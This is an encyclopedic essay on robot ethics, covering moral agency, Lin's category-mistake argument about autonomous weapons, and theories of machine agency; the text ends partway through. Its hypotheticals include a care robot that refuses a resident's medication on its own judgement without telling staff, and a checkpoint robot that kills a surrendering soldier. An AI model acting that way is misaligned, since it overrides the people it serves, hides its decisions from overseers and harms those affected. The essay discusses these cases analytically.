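# Should Humanlike Robots Be Held to Human Moral Standards?

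## Moral agents, moral patients and three kinds of moral standard

Whether people should hold humanlike robots to human moral standards is a question in the ethics of robotics and artificial intelligence. It matters most in practice in the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some philosophers, among them Patrick Lin in a 2015 statement to a United Nations meeting, suspect that demanding respect or moral concern from a machine that cannot have them is a category mistake. The question spans both parts of the field as Müller (2020) divides it in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*: the ethics of AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and the ethics of AI systems as subjects, where the ethics is for the systems themselves.

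In a hypothetical war between two states, an army posts a robot at a checkpoint. The robot has a head and two arms, and it orders people to stop in a spoken voice. A commander switched it on that morning, and nobody has supervised it since. An enemy soldier comes up the road, lays down his rifle and raises his hands, and the robot shoots and kills him.

If a human sentry had fired that shot, most people would say that he did wrong, that he held a man's life in contempt, and that he should stand trial. It is much less clear how far these judgments apply to the robot, and what responsibility then falls on the commander, the army and the company that built it.

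A robot's shape matters less than its other features, though it is what people notice. Nyholm (2023) explains in *Social Robots and Society* that researchers usually use "robot" to mean a machine with a body, sensors that take in its surroundings and actuators that act on them. By that definition, a Roomba vacuum cleaner is a robot, although it looks like a hockey puck. A humanoid robot is one designed to look and behave like a human being. Müller notes that very few robots are humanoid. A humanlike robot may or may not have a mind, but people tend to credit it with one because of its face or voice, a habit known as anthropomorphism or personification.

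### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for them. Agents have duties, and because they have duties they can earn praise and blame, as Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, puts it. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe something for its own sake. (Haksar's word is "recipient", and many philosophers speak instead of a being's moral status or moral standing.)

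The words "for its own sake" exclude duties owed only to someone else. A museum guard has a duty to protect a painting from vandals, but he owes it to the owner and the public, not to the painting. In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) holds that a thing has moral status if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. A cat has moral status on this account because it has an interest in not being in pain, and that interest is the reason not to torment it. A car needs oil to run properly, but it lacks moral status because it has no experience of running well or badly, so nothing that happens to it is good or bad from its own point of view. The checkpoint robot's need for a charged battery looks like the car's need for oil, unless running down somehow matters to the robot.

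DeGrazia therefore ties moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Moral agency instead requires what may be called moral capacity, the ability to grasp moral reasons, care about them and act on them. The human sentry has this capacity. He can see that raised hands are a reason to hold fire, care about that reason and lower his rifle because of it. Even if a machine classified raised hands as surrender very accurately and held its fire every time, it would still be unclear whether it had grasped a reason or cared about one. Philosophers disagree about what moral capacity requires and whether a machine could have it.

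Since agency and patienthood are different properties, there are four ways of combining them.

| | Moral patient | Not a moral patient |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agent | An adult human | Disputed; corporations are the usual candidate |
| Not a moral agent | An infant, a dog | A stone |

Corporations are harder to classify than adult humans or stones. A company signs contracts, follows its own decision procedures and pays fines, yet it feels nothing, and its staff and shareholders are the ones who suffer from its losses. One could therefore call it an agent to whom nobody owes anything for its own sake, though one can reply that people also make all of its decisions. Haksar doubts that anything is an agent without being a patient, unless one uses "agent" in a weak sense that includes nonsentient things such as robots and corporations.

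Some philosophers also deny that anything can be a moral patient without being a moral agent, as infants and dogs are usually thought to be. On Haksar's summary, Kantians hold that persons are the only agents and the only patients. They still condemn cruelty to dogs, because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians count every sentient being, so for them a dog is a patient. Infants are a problem for anyone who wants to treat the two categories as one. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the commonsense view gives infants full moral status, the highest degree, which brings a very strong presumption against killing them or experimenting on them. It concedes that no existing theory fully explains why infants should have this status and most animals should not, but few people would respond to that gap by denying that infants have it.

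So something that lacks moral capacity cannot be a moral agent, but it may still be a moral patient. Suppose someone argues that nothing done to the checkpoint robot could wrong it because it has no morality. This follows only if all moral patients are agents, which would exclude infants as well as robots. People may well owe the robot nothing, but on DeGrazia's account the reason would be that it feels nothing, not that it cannot act morally.

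The dead soldier was a moral agent and a moral patient, whatever killed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a non-utilitarian view on which an agent who acts without justification against the reasons that a being's moral status provides does something wrong and also wrongs that being. A rock is not an agent, so a man killed in a rockfall is harmed but not wronged, unless somebody caused or neglected the danger. If the robot is no more an agent than the rock is, then whoever wronged the soldier was a person, perhaps the commander who posted the robot or the engineers who declared it fit for the job.

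### Conduct, motive and answerability

The term "human moral standards" covers different kinds of demands, and the robot's position depends on the kind. The three-part division below is a working tool for this subject, not an established classification.

A standard of conduct governs what someone or something does, whatever the motive. The law on surrender is mostly of this kind. Article 41 of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I) forbids attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The robot's shot at the checkpoint violates this rule, and one can establish that without knowing anything about the robot's inner life, much as one can test a car's brakes against a required stopping distance.

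A standard that concerns only conduct can still be hard to meet. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands. He must also intend to signal this in a way that only someone negligent or unreasonable would miss. The signals vary between countries and between kinds of military unit, and some soldiers feign surrender in order to attack, which the law calls perfidy. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently sophisticated machine could not recognise surrender, though he expected this to take perhaps decades. His remarks on computer vision are now dated, but better vision systems would not remove the difficulty of recognising intentions.

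Sparrow considers three levels of performance that might be required of a robot. It might have to recognise surrender as well as soldiers actually do, including the careless ones, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered, or almost perfectly. He thinks people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should accept the lowest level, because a robot that reaches it would already reduce the evils of war. Those who think in terms of duties and rights should require at least reasonable effort, since an army owes a surrendering soldier no less when it sends a machine instead of a person. The case for near-perfection is that human soldiers have limited senses and minds, while a machine's performance has no obvious ceiling. Sparrow calls this case arguable and does not settle the matter, but it suggests that the human standard of conduct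 could be too low for a robot.

A standard of motive requires someone to act for certain reasons, such as respect for the person affected. Imagine two human sentries who both hold their fire when the soldier raises his hands, one because he sees a man who is no longer a threat, the other because he fears a court martial. Their conduct is the same, but only the first sentry meets a standard of respect. If the robot had held its fire, it would also have met the standard of conduct. But if it has no moral capacity, it can neither meet nor fail the standard of motive, because it has no motives of the relevant kind. The standard of motive applies to the commander in the ordinary way, because he does have such motives. He may have posted the robot to spare his own troops, or because he did not much care what happened to people on that road.

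A standard of answerability demands that there be someone who can explain what happened, pay compensation or take punishment for it. A human sentry who shot the soldier could face a criminal court. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to kill a combatant who has laid down his arms and surrendered, according to guidance on surrender from DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces. Even human beings can violate a standard of conduct without being held answerable for it. A sentry who shoots a surrendering man in thick smoke, after every reasonable effort to see what he was doing, has still done what soldiers must never do, but few people would blame him. Sparrow mentions this distinction between how to evaluate agents and what their obligations are as an objection to requiring only reasonable effort.

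Engineers can read the robot's logs, which may explain the shot, and the army can scrap it, but this doesn't punish anyone, because the robot feels nothing. Compensation is easier, because a state can pay the soldier's family whether or not anyone acted from a bad motive. Blame and punishment require a person who meets the conditions for being responsible. When a machine causes a wrong and no human meets those conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap, though they disagree about whether such gaps exist.

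### Autonomous weapons and the laws of war

The checkpoint robot is an autonomous weapon under the definition that the United States Department of Defense adopted in 2012, which Sparrow quotes: a weapon system that can select and engage targets by itself after activation. The definition does not require a human shape or artificial intelligence. Read broadly, it already covers missiles that home in on enemy radar, point-defence systems and many loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the campaign group PAX, separates older systems from newer ones. Older systems respond to simple targets such as incoming shells, and their user stays close by and can switch them off. Newer systems move about more, use AI to recognise more complex targets and sometimes operate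 in swarms, all of which makes it harder for the user to know what will trigger them. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an international instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

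The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how armed conflict is fought. Three of their rules, all contained in Additional Protocol I, come up constantly in this debate. Distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct operations only against military objectives. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. Proportionality (Article 51) forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If a crowded bus had stood behind an armed attacker at the checkpoint, this rule could have forbidden a shot that distinction alone would allow. Precautions (Article 57) apply before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify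 the target and must choose means that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must also give warning where circumstances permit, and someone must call the attack off if the target turns out not to be a military one. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must also determine beforehand whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The critics' main legal objection to autonomous weapons concerns distinction, because they doubt that a computer has the judgement to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Other objections rest on the Martens Clause, which appears in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. Under this clause, established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty rule applies.

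## Patrick Lin's argument against personifying robots

In April 2015 CCW member states held a five-day meeting of experts in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. The chairman, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, had invited Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, to speak on whether such weapons violate a right to life or the Martens Clause. Lin spoke on 16 April, and the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists him on a panel with two critics of the weapons: Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch had argued in *Shaking the Foundations* that fully autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life and to a remedy and undermine human dignity, and Lin examined whether objections of this kind hold up.

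His prepared text is *The right to life and the Martens Clause* (2015). Four days later, The Atlantic published an essay he adapted from it, according to the publication list of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which Lin directs. Other outlets also carried the essay. Defense One titled it *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, and Nextgov's subheading warns against anthropomorphising machines.

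Most of the essay repeats the testimony word for word, but a few of the changes matter. In the text he prepared for the delegates in Geneva, Lin argued that there is little point in judging autonomous weapons by a human standard of respect if they have no capacity for it. In the Defense One essay, he kept this argument and added the sentence that best sums up his idea: "This is less a technology failure than it is a category mistake."

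He also moved a distinction from the end of the testimony to the beginning of the essay. Some objections to autonomous weapons are technical, such as the objection that software can't reliably tell a combatant with a gun from a civilian with an ice-cream cone, and engineers may one day answer them. An objection from human rights would still apply however much the software improved, and Lin wanted to examine that kind by itself. Putting the distinction first makes it easier to see how narrow his argument is.

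The other changes are small. The "many soldiers" described as openly racist and nationalistic in the testimony became "some soldiers" in the essay. One claim about machines also changed its meaning, perhaps by accident. Computers are "incapable of understanding or emotions" in the testimony and "incapable of understanding our emotions" in the essay. A program that reliably labelled frightened faces would count against the second claim, at least on a loose reading of "understanding", but not against the first. Lin's argument needs the first claim, because a torturer may be very good at recognising fear without being respectful.

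### The argument step by step

Lin did not number his premises, but one can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Critics fault autonomous weapons for failing to respect the people they kill, even when those people are lawful targets.
2. Respect requires the capacity to reflect on a killing and to act for moral reasons, and machines lack this capacity.
3. A standard that rests on a capacity does not apply to something that lacks the capacity.
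4. Therefore the charge that an autonomous weapon fails to respect its victims is a category mistake, and does not identify a technical failing.

A category mistake applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks how much Tuesday weighs. A stone can't see, but nobody calls it blind, because blindness is a defect only in the kind of thing that could have had sight. If Lin is right, the checkpoint robot is likewise not the kind of thing that could have respect, so it neither showed contempt for the surrendering soldier's life nor failed to respect it.

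Lin uses personification to explain why people make the mistake. He grants that being hunted by a robot would seem creepy, but asks what is so undignified about a machine's clean shot when people don't think it undignified for a human shooter to blow off parts of someone's body and face. He warns that anyone trying to identify what is evil about autonomous weapons should be careful not to personify them, since this risks "slipping in a human standard that should not apply to mere tools". People can personify even a weapon without a humanlike body, such as a box on wheels, just by calling it a killer that decides whom to hunt.

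The warning against personifying robots is not one of the argument's premises. If steps 1 to 3 are sound, the charge is a category mistake whether or not anyone arrived at it by personifying a machine. Someone who personifies robots might also still have a good objection to arming them.

Step 2 depends on what machines are like. Lin expected no change in the foreseeable future, but he made the key sentence conditional on these weapons lacking moral capacity. If a machine ever acquired that capacity, step 3 would no longer rule out accusing it of disrespect in the ordinary sense.

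### Whom the critics accuse

Step 1 conflates two of the critics' complaints: that the machine fails to respect the person it kills, and that human beings fail to respect him when they let a machine decide whether to kill him.

Much of what critics have written is of the second kind. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quoted in Foreign Policy's *In Defense of Killer Robots* (2015), holds that "allowing" machines to make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line", which is an objection to what people do. Susienka similarly argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that judges, doctors and citizens who outsource grave decisions to AI risk degrading themselves and the people those decisions concern, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Neither objection attributes an attitude to a machine. The German ruling on hijacked airliners, which Lin cites to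 show how seriously a court can take dignity, also condemned a law that people had made.

Heyns starts from almost the same observation as Lin. In a passage that Haiden (2025) quotes in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Heyns concedes that some humans lack any understanding of the importance of life, but says that machines "by their very nature can never have it". Lin likewise notes that robots can never act for any reasons, let alone the right ones, whereas a soldier might. Lin infers that the standard of respect doesn't apply to machines, while Heyns infers that machines should not make the decision.

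Both inferences could be correct. A four-year-old can't weigh the evidence in a murder trial, so we don't blame him for failing to do it, and we don't let him sit on the jury. Similarly, if there is a rule that only beings capable of respect may decide to kill, people who assign that decision to a machine can break the rule even if the machine breaks none, and they can't use step 3 as a defence.

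This version of the complaint also avoids the objection about personification. The dead soldier's sister would be personifying the robot if she called it heartless, but Heyns worries that the robot is not someone who could have had a heart at all.

So Lin needs some reason to doubt the rule itself, and his remarks about soldiers can provide one. He asks whether respect is a real requirement or "just a romantic notion that doesn't really exist in modern conflicts". Nobody demands that soldiers consider the gravity of what they are doing each time they pull a trigger. Very few think about their enemies' hopes and fears. At most they check whether the target is legal, and some act out of hatred.

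This doesn't prove that no standard of respect exists, because people often violate standards they accept. Lin himself calls hatred a "degrading" motivation and says that soldiers may not be as virtuous as they ought to be, which makes sense only if some standard applies to them. His remarks about soldiers are also in some tension with the charge of a category mistake. If respect is a romantic notion, it applies to no one in war, and the difference in capacity between soldiers and machines is irrelevant.

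But the comparison does raise a problem for the critics. Suppose a sentry who despises the enemy lawfully shoots an armed attacker without a thought. If this doesn't violate the attacker's dignity, then his dignity can't depend on whether anyone actually respects him. Critics can reply that the sentry was at least capable of respect, but it isn't obvious how the attacker benefits from being killed by someone who could have respected him and didn't.

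### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Step 3 resembles an old principle in ethics, usually associated with Kant, that "ought implies can". Someone who is unable to do something has no duty to do it. A bystander who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though he may have a duty to shout for help. Lin doesn't appeal to the principle by name. He came closest to it in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, an earlier report for the US Navy (Lin, Bekey and Abney 2008), which discusses robots with what it calls a "slave morality". Such a robot can choose the means to its goals but not the goals, which its commanders set. It could disobey an order only by mistake, whereas a human soldier, or even a human slave, is presumably able to refuse. The report concludes that nobody can blame the robot, because blame requires the freedom to disobey.

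"Ought implies can" partly supports step 3. If the checkpoint robot can't respect anyone, it has no duty of respect to violate by shooting. But the principle supports much less than one might want, for two reasons.

"Ought implies can" limits the duties only of whoever is unable to act. If a hotel puts a mannequin in the lifeguard's chair to save money and a guest drowns, the mannequin had no duty to rescue him, and it would be silly to call it callous. But the hotel could have hired someone who swims, so the principle doesn't excuse the hotel. The commander who posted the robot is in the hotel's position if a human sentry was available and the soldier on the road was owed one. The principle doesn't determine whether he was owed one, which is the real dispute.

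Applying the principle to every standard would also excuse too much. If the army had never given the robot a means of recognising surrender, the robot would be unable to spare a man who raises his hands. If inability always removed the standard, the law on surrender would not apply when the robot shot him, and an army could escape the rule by buying worse sensors. A car that can't stop within the required distance is still subject to the brake test, so it fails and its owner may not drive it.

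Separating two uses of "ought" avoids this result. When people say that a sentry ought to hold his fire, they give him a duty, and "ought implies can" applies. When they say that a car ought to stop within forty metres, they state a specification, and the duty belongs to those who build, inspect and drive the car. A machine's inability to do something does not by itself exempt the machine from a standard. Step 3 is plausible for standards that make sense only for beings with a certain capacity, and respect seems to be one of them. Lin's own wording, "a human standard based on that capacity", rightly limits the claim to such standards.

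### Bullets, missiles and dogs

Lin supports step 3 with examples. He says no one demands that a bullet or guided missile be considerate and respectful before it "agrees to be fired", yet both are legal weapons. Nobody demands it of dogs in war either. In all of these cases, he argues, people don't insist on moral reflection because the weapons lack the capacity for it.

A competing explanation for why we don't demand respect from a bullet is that the demand already falls on the rifleman, who chose the man to shoot. By contrast, no human being had picked out the soldier on the road when the checkpoint robot fired. Haiden rejects comparisons with earlier kinds of mechanised killing for this reason. He argues that people always made the decision to kill, even when machines did the killing, whereas an autonomous weapon may make a decision that no operator foresaw. This difference may matter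 more as armies buy such weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* cites CNBC reporting that military robots from a company called Foundation will need to make "fully autonomous decisions" in some situations where time is short.

The guided missile is a better example for Lin than the bullet because it steers itself after launch. If a pilot chose the tank it flies towards, though, the missile is still carrying out a human choice. Missiles that search for a radar signal and strike whatever emits it come much closer to selecting a target. But they already count as autonomous weapons on a broad definition, so a critic can object to them too, and their legality won't persuade someone who thinks the law is too permissive.

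Lin could reply that saying a robot "selects" or "decides" may itself personify the robot. A landmine also "selects" its victim, in that it explodes under whoever steps on it, but nobody thinks the mine has made a choice. A robot that fires when its sensors and software produce a certain result could be a landmine with a far more complicated trigger.

This reply is good as far as it goes, but Lin still has to say whether the robot really chooses whom to kill. If it does, it is not much like a bullet. If it doesn't, nobody chose to kill this particular man, and one can ask whether it is permissible to arrange a killing that way. People can object to a weapon without attributing any attitude to it, as Lin himself does when he condemns anti-personnel mines because they are indiscriminate and kill or maim many children.

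Lin points out that people don't ask dogs to respect the enemy, even though dogs are conscious and come closer to human-like cognition than machines can. Dogs are therefore exempt because they lack moral capacity, even though they can feel. The example has the same weakness as the missile as a parallel to autonomous weapons, at least when a handler sends the dog after a man he has chosen. A closer parallel would be an army releasing a pack of dogs into a town to attack anyone they took for an enemy, and few of the townspeople would be reassured by the fact that nobody demands respect from dogs.

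Lin doesn't mention that a dog, though exempt from the standard of respect, is still a moral patient on DeGrazia's account. His argument therefore leaves open what people owe to machines. He calls autonomous weapons "mere tools", but that label has to rest on the separate claim that they lack sentience or interests. He also lists dogs among the "weapons", and being a weapon evidently doesn't stop a dog from being a moral patient.

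### Which standards the argument removes

Lin sometimes asks whether people should apply "human standards" at all to machines without the human capacity for moral concern. Read literally, this question would cover the rules on surrender and civilians as well as respect. His argument supports only the narrower claim that standards of motive don't apply to such machines.

Lin's argument against personifying robots still leaves room for standards of conduct, and he relies on them. He suggests that autonomous weapons might be evil in themselves because they aim too well. If they inflicted mortal wounds more precisely, deaths in the field and in hospital could exceed humanitarian guidelines that grew out of concern about unnecessary suffering. He also asks whether such weapons need to kill at all. A robot isn't alive and has no moral imperative to protect itself, so if wounding a combatant is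 better than killing him, shooting to kill may be superfluous. This would hold the robot to a stricter standard of conduct than a frightened human sentry because it is a machine.

The demand for answerability also remains, although a machine can no more answer for a death than it can respect the dead. Lin suggests that the law could simply assign a responsible party, even if this might be unfair to that party. He thus moves the demand from the machine to a person instead of calling it a category mistake.

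He then makes the same argument about respect. If moral reflection is required, he says, it could perhaps take place in the design of the weapons, since humans program and deploy them, and political leaders authorise the fighting. At the checkpoint, the engineers could have considered how people surrender and programmed the robot to hold its fire in doubtful cases. The commander could have asked whether the robot was suitable for that road. These people have moral capacity, so they are not exempt under step 3.

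The engineers and the commander can't reflect on the particular man who came up the road, because they didn't know that he would. Heyns, in the passage that Haiden quotes, wants someone to "sign off" on the use of force in each particular case. Lin's suggestion works only if respect can be general, as it would have to be for a gunner who shells a position without seeing who is in it. In practice, the engineers may also assume that the commander will do the reflecting, while the commander assumes that the engineers already have. Lin admits that this is easier to say than to put into practice and enforce.

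### The 2008 report

Lin had earlier given standards of conduct a large role in a report he wrote with Bekey and Abney. Their goal was a machine that commits fewer unlawful acts than human soldiers do, not a perfectly ethical robot. They called this a low standard but a profoundly important hurdle. Robots wouldn't take revenge for dead comrades or shoot out of panic.

To reach that goal, they proposed that engineers program in the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how a force may fight on a given mission. These would serve as a "proxy" for a full morality, so that nobody would first have to settle which ethical theory is true. The robot could learn better ways to achieve its goals, but it could not overwrite the laws. They acknowledged that even this might be hard. For example, a robot ordered to protect people from injury would have to recognize that a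 surgeon holding a knife over a wounded fighter isn't attacking him.

None of this conflicts with Lin's later argument, because a machine can obey a rule without respecting anyone. The report's language is harder to reconcile with that argument. Lin and colleagues recommend giving robots a "virtuous partial character", and they explain virtue ethics as the view that morality lies in character, which actions merely reveal. By 2015 Lin held that robots can't act for any reasons at all, which makes calling a robot virtuous look like the kind of personification he warned against. But the proposal is more modest than it sounds, since the robot's "virtue" consists largely of obeying its programmed rules.

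The two positions agree on punishment. Lin and colleagues conclude in the 2008 report, "Without moral agency, there can be harm but not guilt." Reforming a robot only means repairing it, and destroying a dangerous one is a precaution, as it is with a dangerous animal. They also note that, on a Kantian view, questions about the ethics of an obedient robot reduce to questions about the ethics of its commander. They count this against the Kantian view, because it neglects the consequences of using robots. In a 2010 interview with The Next Web, Lin doubted that the right programming would solve every problem with robots, given how often ordinary software crashes after years of testing.

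### What Lin leaves open

Stanford's page for *The right to life and the Martens Clause* misleadingly credits Lin with the observation that killing by machine violates a right to dignity, even if the machine complies with the laws of war. In the testimony, Lin attributes this claim to critics of autonomous weapons. He himself says that human dignity is arguably more basic than the right to life, and that the critics' claims seem reasonable but need more explanation.

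Lin doesn't reject those claims either. He cites German law to show that it is not absurd to put dignity above security. He even sketches an argument for the critics, that computers process people as mere numbers, which may be worse than treating them as objects. He then says that a "prior question" remains, whether human standards apply to such machines, and that all these questions need more study.

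Lin says fears of a dystopian future could justify a ban if someone can articulate and defend them. But he thinks the concepts of dignity and public conscience are currently too vague to support a ban on a technology with civilian and perhaps humanitarian uses. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* likewise describes human dignity as contested and difficult to operationalise. Without sharper concepts, Lin thinks, the objection amounts to a "yuck" factor, and he notes that people once felt the same way about organ transplants and blood transfusions. By contrast, an early campaigner writing in ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* describes near-universal repugnance as a possible "engine" for a movement against killer robots. Repugnance may well drive a movement, but Lin's examples are a good reason not to treat it as proof that a technology is wrong.

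Lin also warns that the critics' principles could count against other technologies. If killing without meaningful human control violates dignity, then cyberweapons are objectionable too. They often attack autonomously and spread indiscriminately, they can cause physical harm, and Lin says nobody can stop them. Self-driving cars might also be objectionable. An engineer may program a car to hit one person instead of five when it can't avoid a crash, and on some accounts a car that makes such a decision violates the right to life.

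Critics could accept the first consequence and oppose cyberweapons too. They can resist the second by pointing out that nobody sends a car out to kill, but they would then need to explain why a machine's purpose matters if they object to machines making lethal decisions. Haiden, who thinks the dignity objection is really about consciousness, accepts that it applies wherever non-conscious systems gain the power to kill. Lin's own argument also applies to cars. Calling a car callous towards a pedestrian would be a category mistake, but regulators could still require the car to brake in time.

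Cars became one of the main subjects of Lin's later work. The publication list of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which runs to August 2024, includes many pieces on them, along with a 2016 interview on killer robots and *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018), in which Lin looks for an ethical issue common to every kind of AI. The category mistake does not appear in any of the titles.

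## What a machine would need to be a moral agent

Lin's argument works only if machines can't act for moral reasons. Whether any machine could do so depends on what moral agency requires, and philosophers have given very different answers. A robot in a nursing home is a simpler case for comparing those answers than the checkpoint robot, because people disagree about killing in war no matter who does it.

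Imagine a humanoid robot that hands out the evening medicines there. One resident, a woman with epilepsy, seems unusually drowsy. Drowsiness can be a side effect of her tablets, and the robot's software has learned from earlier residents' records to hold back a dose in such cases. She asks for the tablets anyway. The robot refuses, kindly tells her that it doesn't want her to come to harm, and closes the drawer. None of the staff know about the refusal when she has a seizure that night and breaks her hip.

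If a human nurse had done this, people would ask what she knew and how careful she had been, and many would blame her to some degree.

### Understanding, free choice and intention

On the standard view, the robot is not a candidate for blame. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma counts people and dogs as agents because they perform acts, but not trees, because growing leaves isn't an act. A moral agent must also be accountable for its behaviour, and Himma reports that philosophers generally think this requires the capacity to choose freely and the capacity to know right from wrong. Free choice requires at least that the agent itself directly cause its behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man hasn't freely chosen what he does next. Himma breaks knowledge of right and wrong down into having moral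 concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

The care robot does surprisingly well on this list. Its software picked out a relevant fact, applied something like a rule against giving sedating drugs to drowsy people, and directly caused the refusal. Its makers did so only indirectly, as a nurse's parents and teachers indirectly cause what the nurse does. Himma notes that consciousness is not explicitly on the list, but he thinks the listed capacities presuppose it, because praise and censure are rational responses only to a being that can feel things like pride and shame.

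Himma's argument shows that scolding an unconscious machine is pointless, but it is less clear that such a machine can't do wrong. Scolding a nurse who has fallen into a permanent coma is pointless too, yet she may still have done wrong before the coma. Himma could answer that the nurse was able to feel shame when she acted, while the robot never was.

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, thinks the robot's problem is a lack of intention. She borrows the traditional philosophical account of human action, which has five conditions:

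1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes this movement and rationally directs it.
4. The movement has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it.

The robot's internal computation caused the drawer to close, and a woman went without her tablets. Johnson accepts that computers can affect people in this way, but she holds that they have no mental states. Even if we described their states as beliefs and desires, computers would, in her view, still lack what she calls "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom.

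Johnson thinks computers are not morally neutral, and that it is a mistake to apply morality only to the people who use them. A branch that falls on someone and a robot that is running both behave from necessity, but the branch is a natural object, while people built the robot and put it in that corridor for a purpose. She therefore calls computer systems moral entities, though not moral agents, and wants any moral evaluation to cover the designer, the machine and the user together. Brey (2014) similarly treats artefacts as "moral factors" in networks of people and things. He allows that future robots may have some capacity for moral deliberation, but expects them to lack other important features of human agents.

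The appeal to freedom is the weakest part of Johnson's case. If freedom means that a choice has no prior causes, nurses probably don't have it. If it means acting on one's own beliefs and desires without coercion, then whether the robot can be free depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. Simon (2020) argues that robots can't be moral agents because their decisions result only from their programming, but this argument has the same problem, since genes and upbringing shape people's decisions too.

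### Feeling and the grasp of harm

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) concedes that genes and culture program people in some ways. She worries about algorithms because they have no feelings to help them change their programming. Someone with a religious education may become dissatisfied and change the course of her life, but a killer robot can't become a pacifist after considering what it has done.

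In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which gives to charity, respects rights, insults people and betrays them, all without feeling empathy or guilt. It can do good and harm, but that isn't enough to make it a moral agent, since a hurricane can do harm too. To show that it isn't one, Véliz imagines it standing on a woman's foot. The woman tells it that this hurts, and it steps off. Because it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that her pain was its reason for moving. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, and has no idea what aching arms feel like.

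Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs by themselves never move anyone to act morally. People can sympathise with pain they haven't felt, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. But on this view, a being that has never felt anything has no values, only a list of items with numerical weights. A list such as "safety 0.8, wishes 0.5" might be all that lay behind the care robot's kind words.

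Not everyone accepts Hume's premise. Kant describes a man who is cold and indifferent to other people's suffering but helps them because he sees that he ought to, and Kant thinks his help has moral worth. Véliz can reply that even this man has suffered, so he knows what he is relieving. But then his feelings matter as a source of knowledge, not as a motive, and it is an open question whether a being could get that knowledge in another way. Human cases can't settle this, because every doctor or nurse has felt something.

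Véliz also considers the objection that acting like a moral agent is enough to be one. She replies first that algorithms follow proxies for moral reasons rather than the reasons themselves. A programmer who wants a machine not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but then it won't vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but the machine will eventually face a case that no exception covers. Second, she replies that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and deploy them will escape responsibility.

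The point about proxies holds against many real systems, such as the care robot, whose measure of drowsiness was a poor proxy for danger. But it doesn't apply to a moral zombie, which by definition behaves as well as people do and would vaccinate the child. The risk that designers will escape blame is a reason to avoid calling machines agents, but it doesn't show that they aren't agents. Designers could be to blame even if machines were agents, just as a doctor who prescribes the wrong dose is to blame even though the nurse who gave it was an agent too. So Véliz's case against the perfect zombie depends entirely on her claim that one can't act for moral reasons without feelings.

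### Agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) try to avoid the dispute about minds. They hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes it, meaning the set of features an observer takes into account. The woman in bed sees the robot as something that speaks, brings tablets and sometimes refuses them, while an engineer sees it as a set of sensors and a large table of numbers.

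At the chosen level, an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, as the robot does when the woman speaks to it. It is autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, for instance by starting its evening round without being told to. It is adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes, as the care robot did when it learned from the records of earlier residents. A heating system with a thermostat and a timer is interactive and, in a limited sense, autonomous, but it is not adaptable because it never changes its own rules.

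An agent of this kind is a moral agent if it can act for good or evil. Floridi and Sanders determine which it has done by setting a threshold on the observed features. Suppose the only relevant feature is how late a resident gets her prescribed dose, and the threshold is two hours. Let *d*(*a*) be the delay in hours resulting from an act *a*. The robot is morally good if *d*(*a*) ≤ 2 for every act, and morally evil if *d*(*a*) > 2 for even one, as happened on the night of the seizure.

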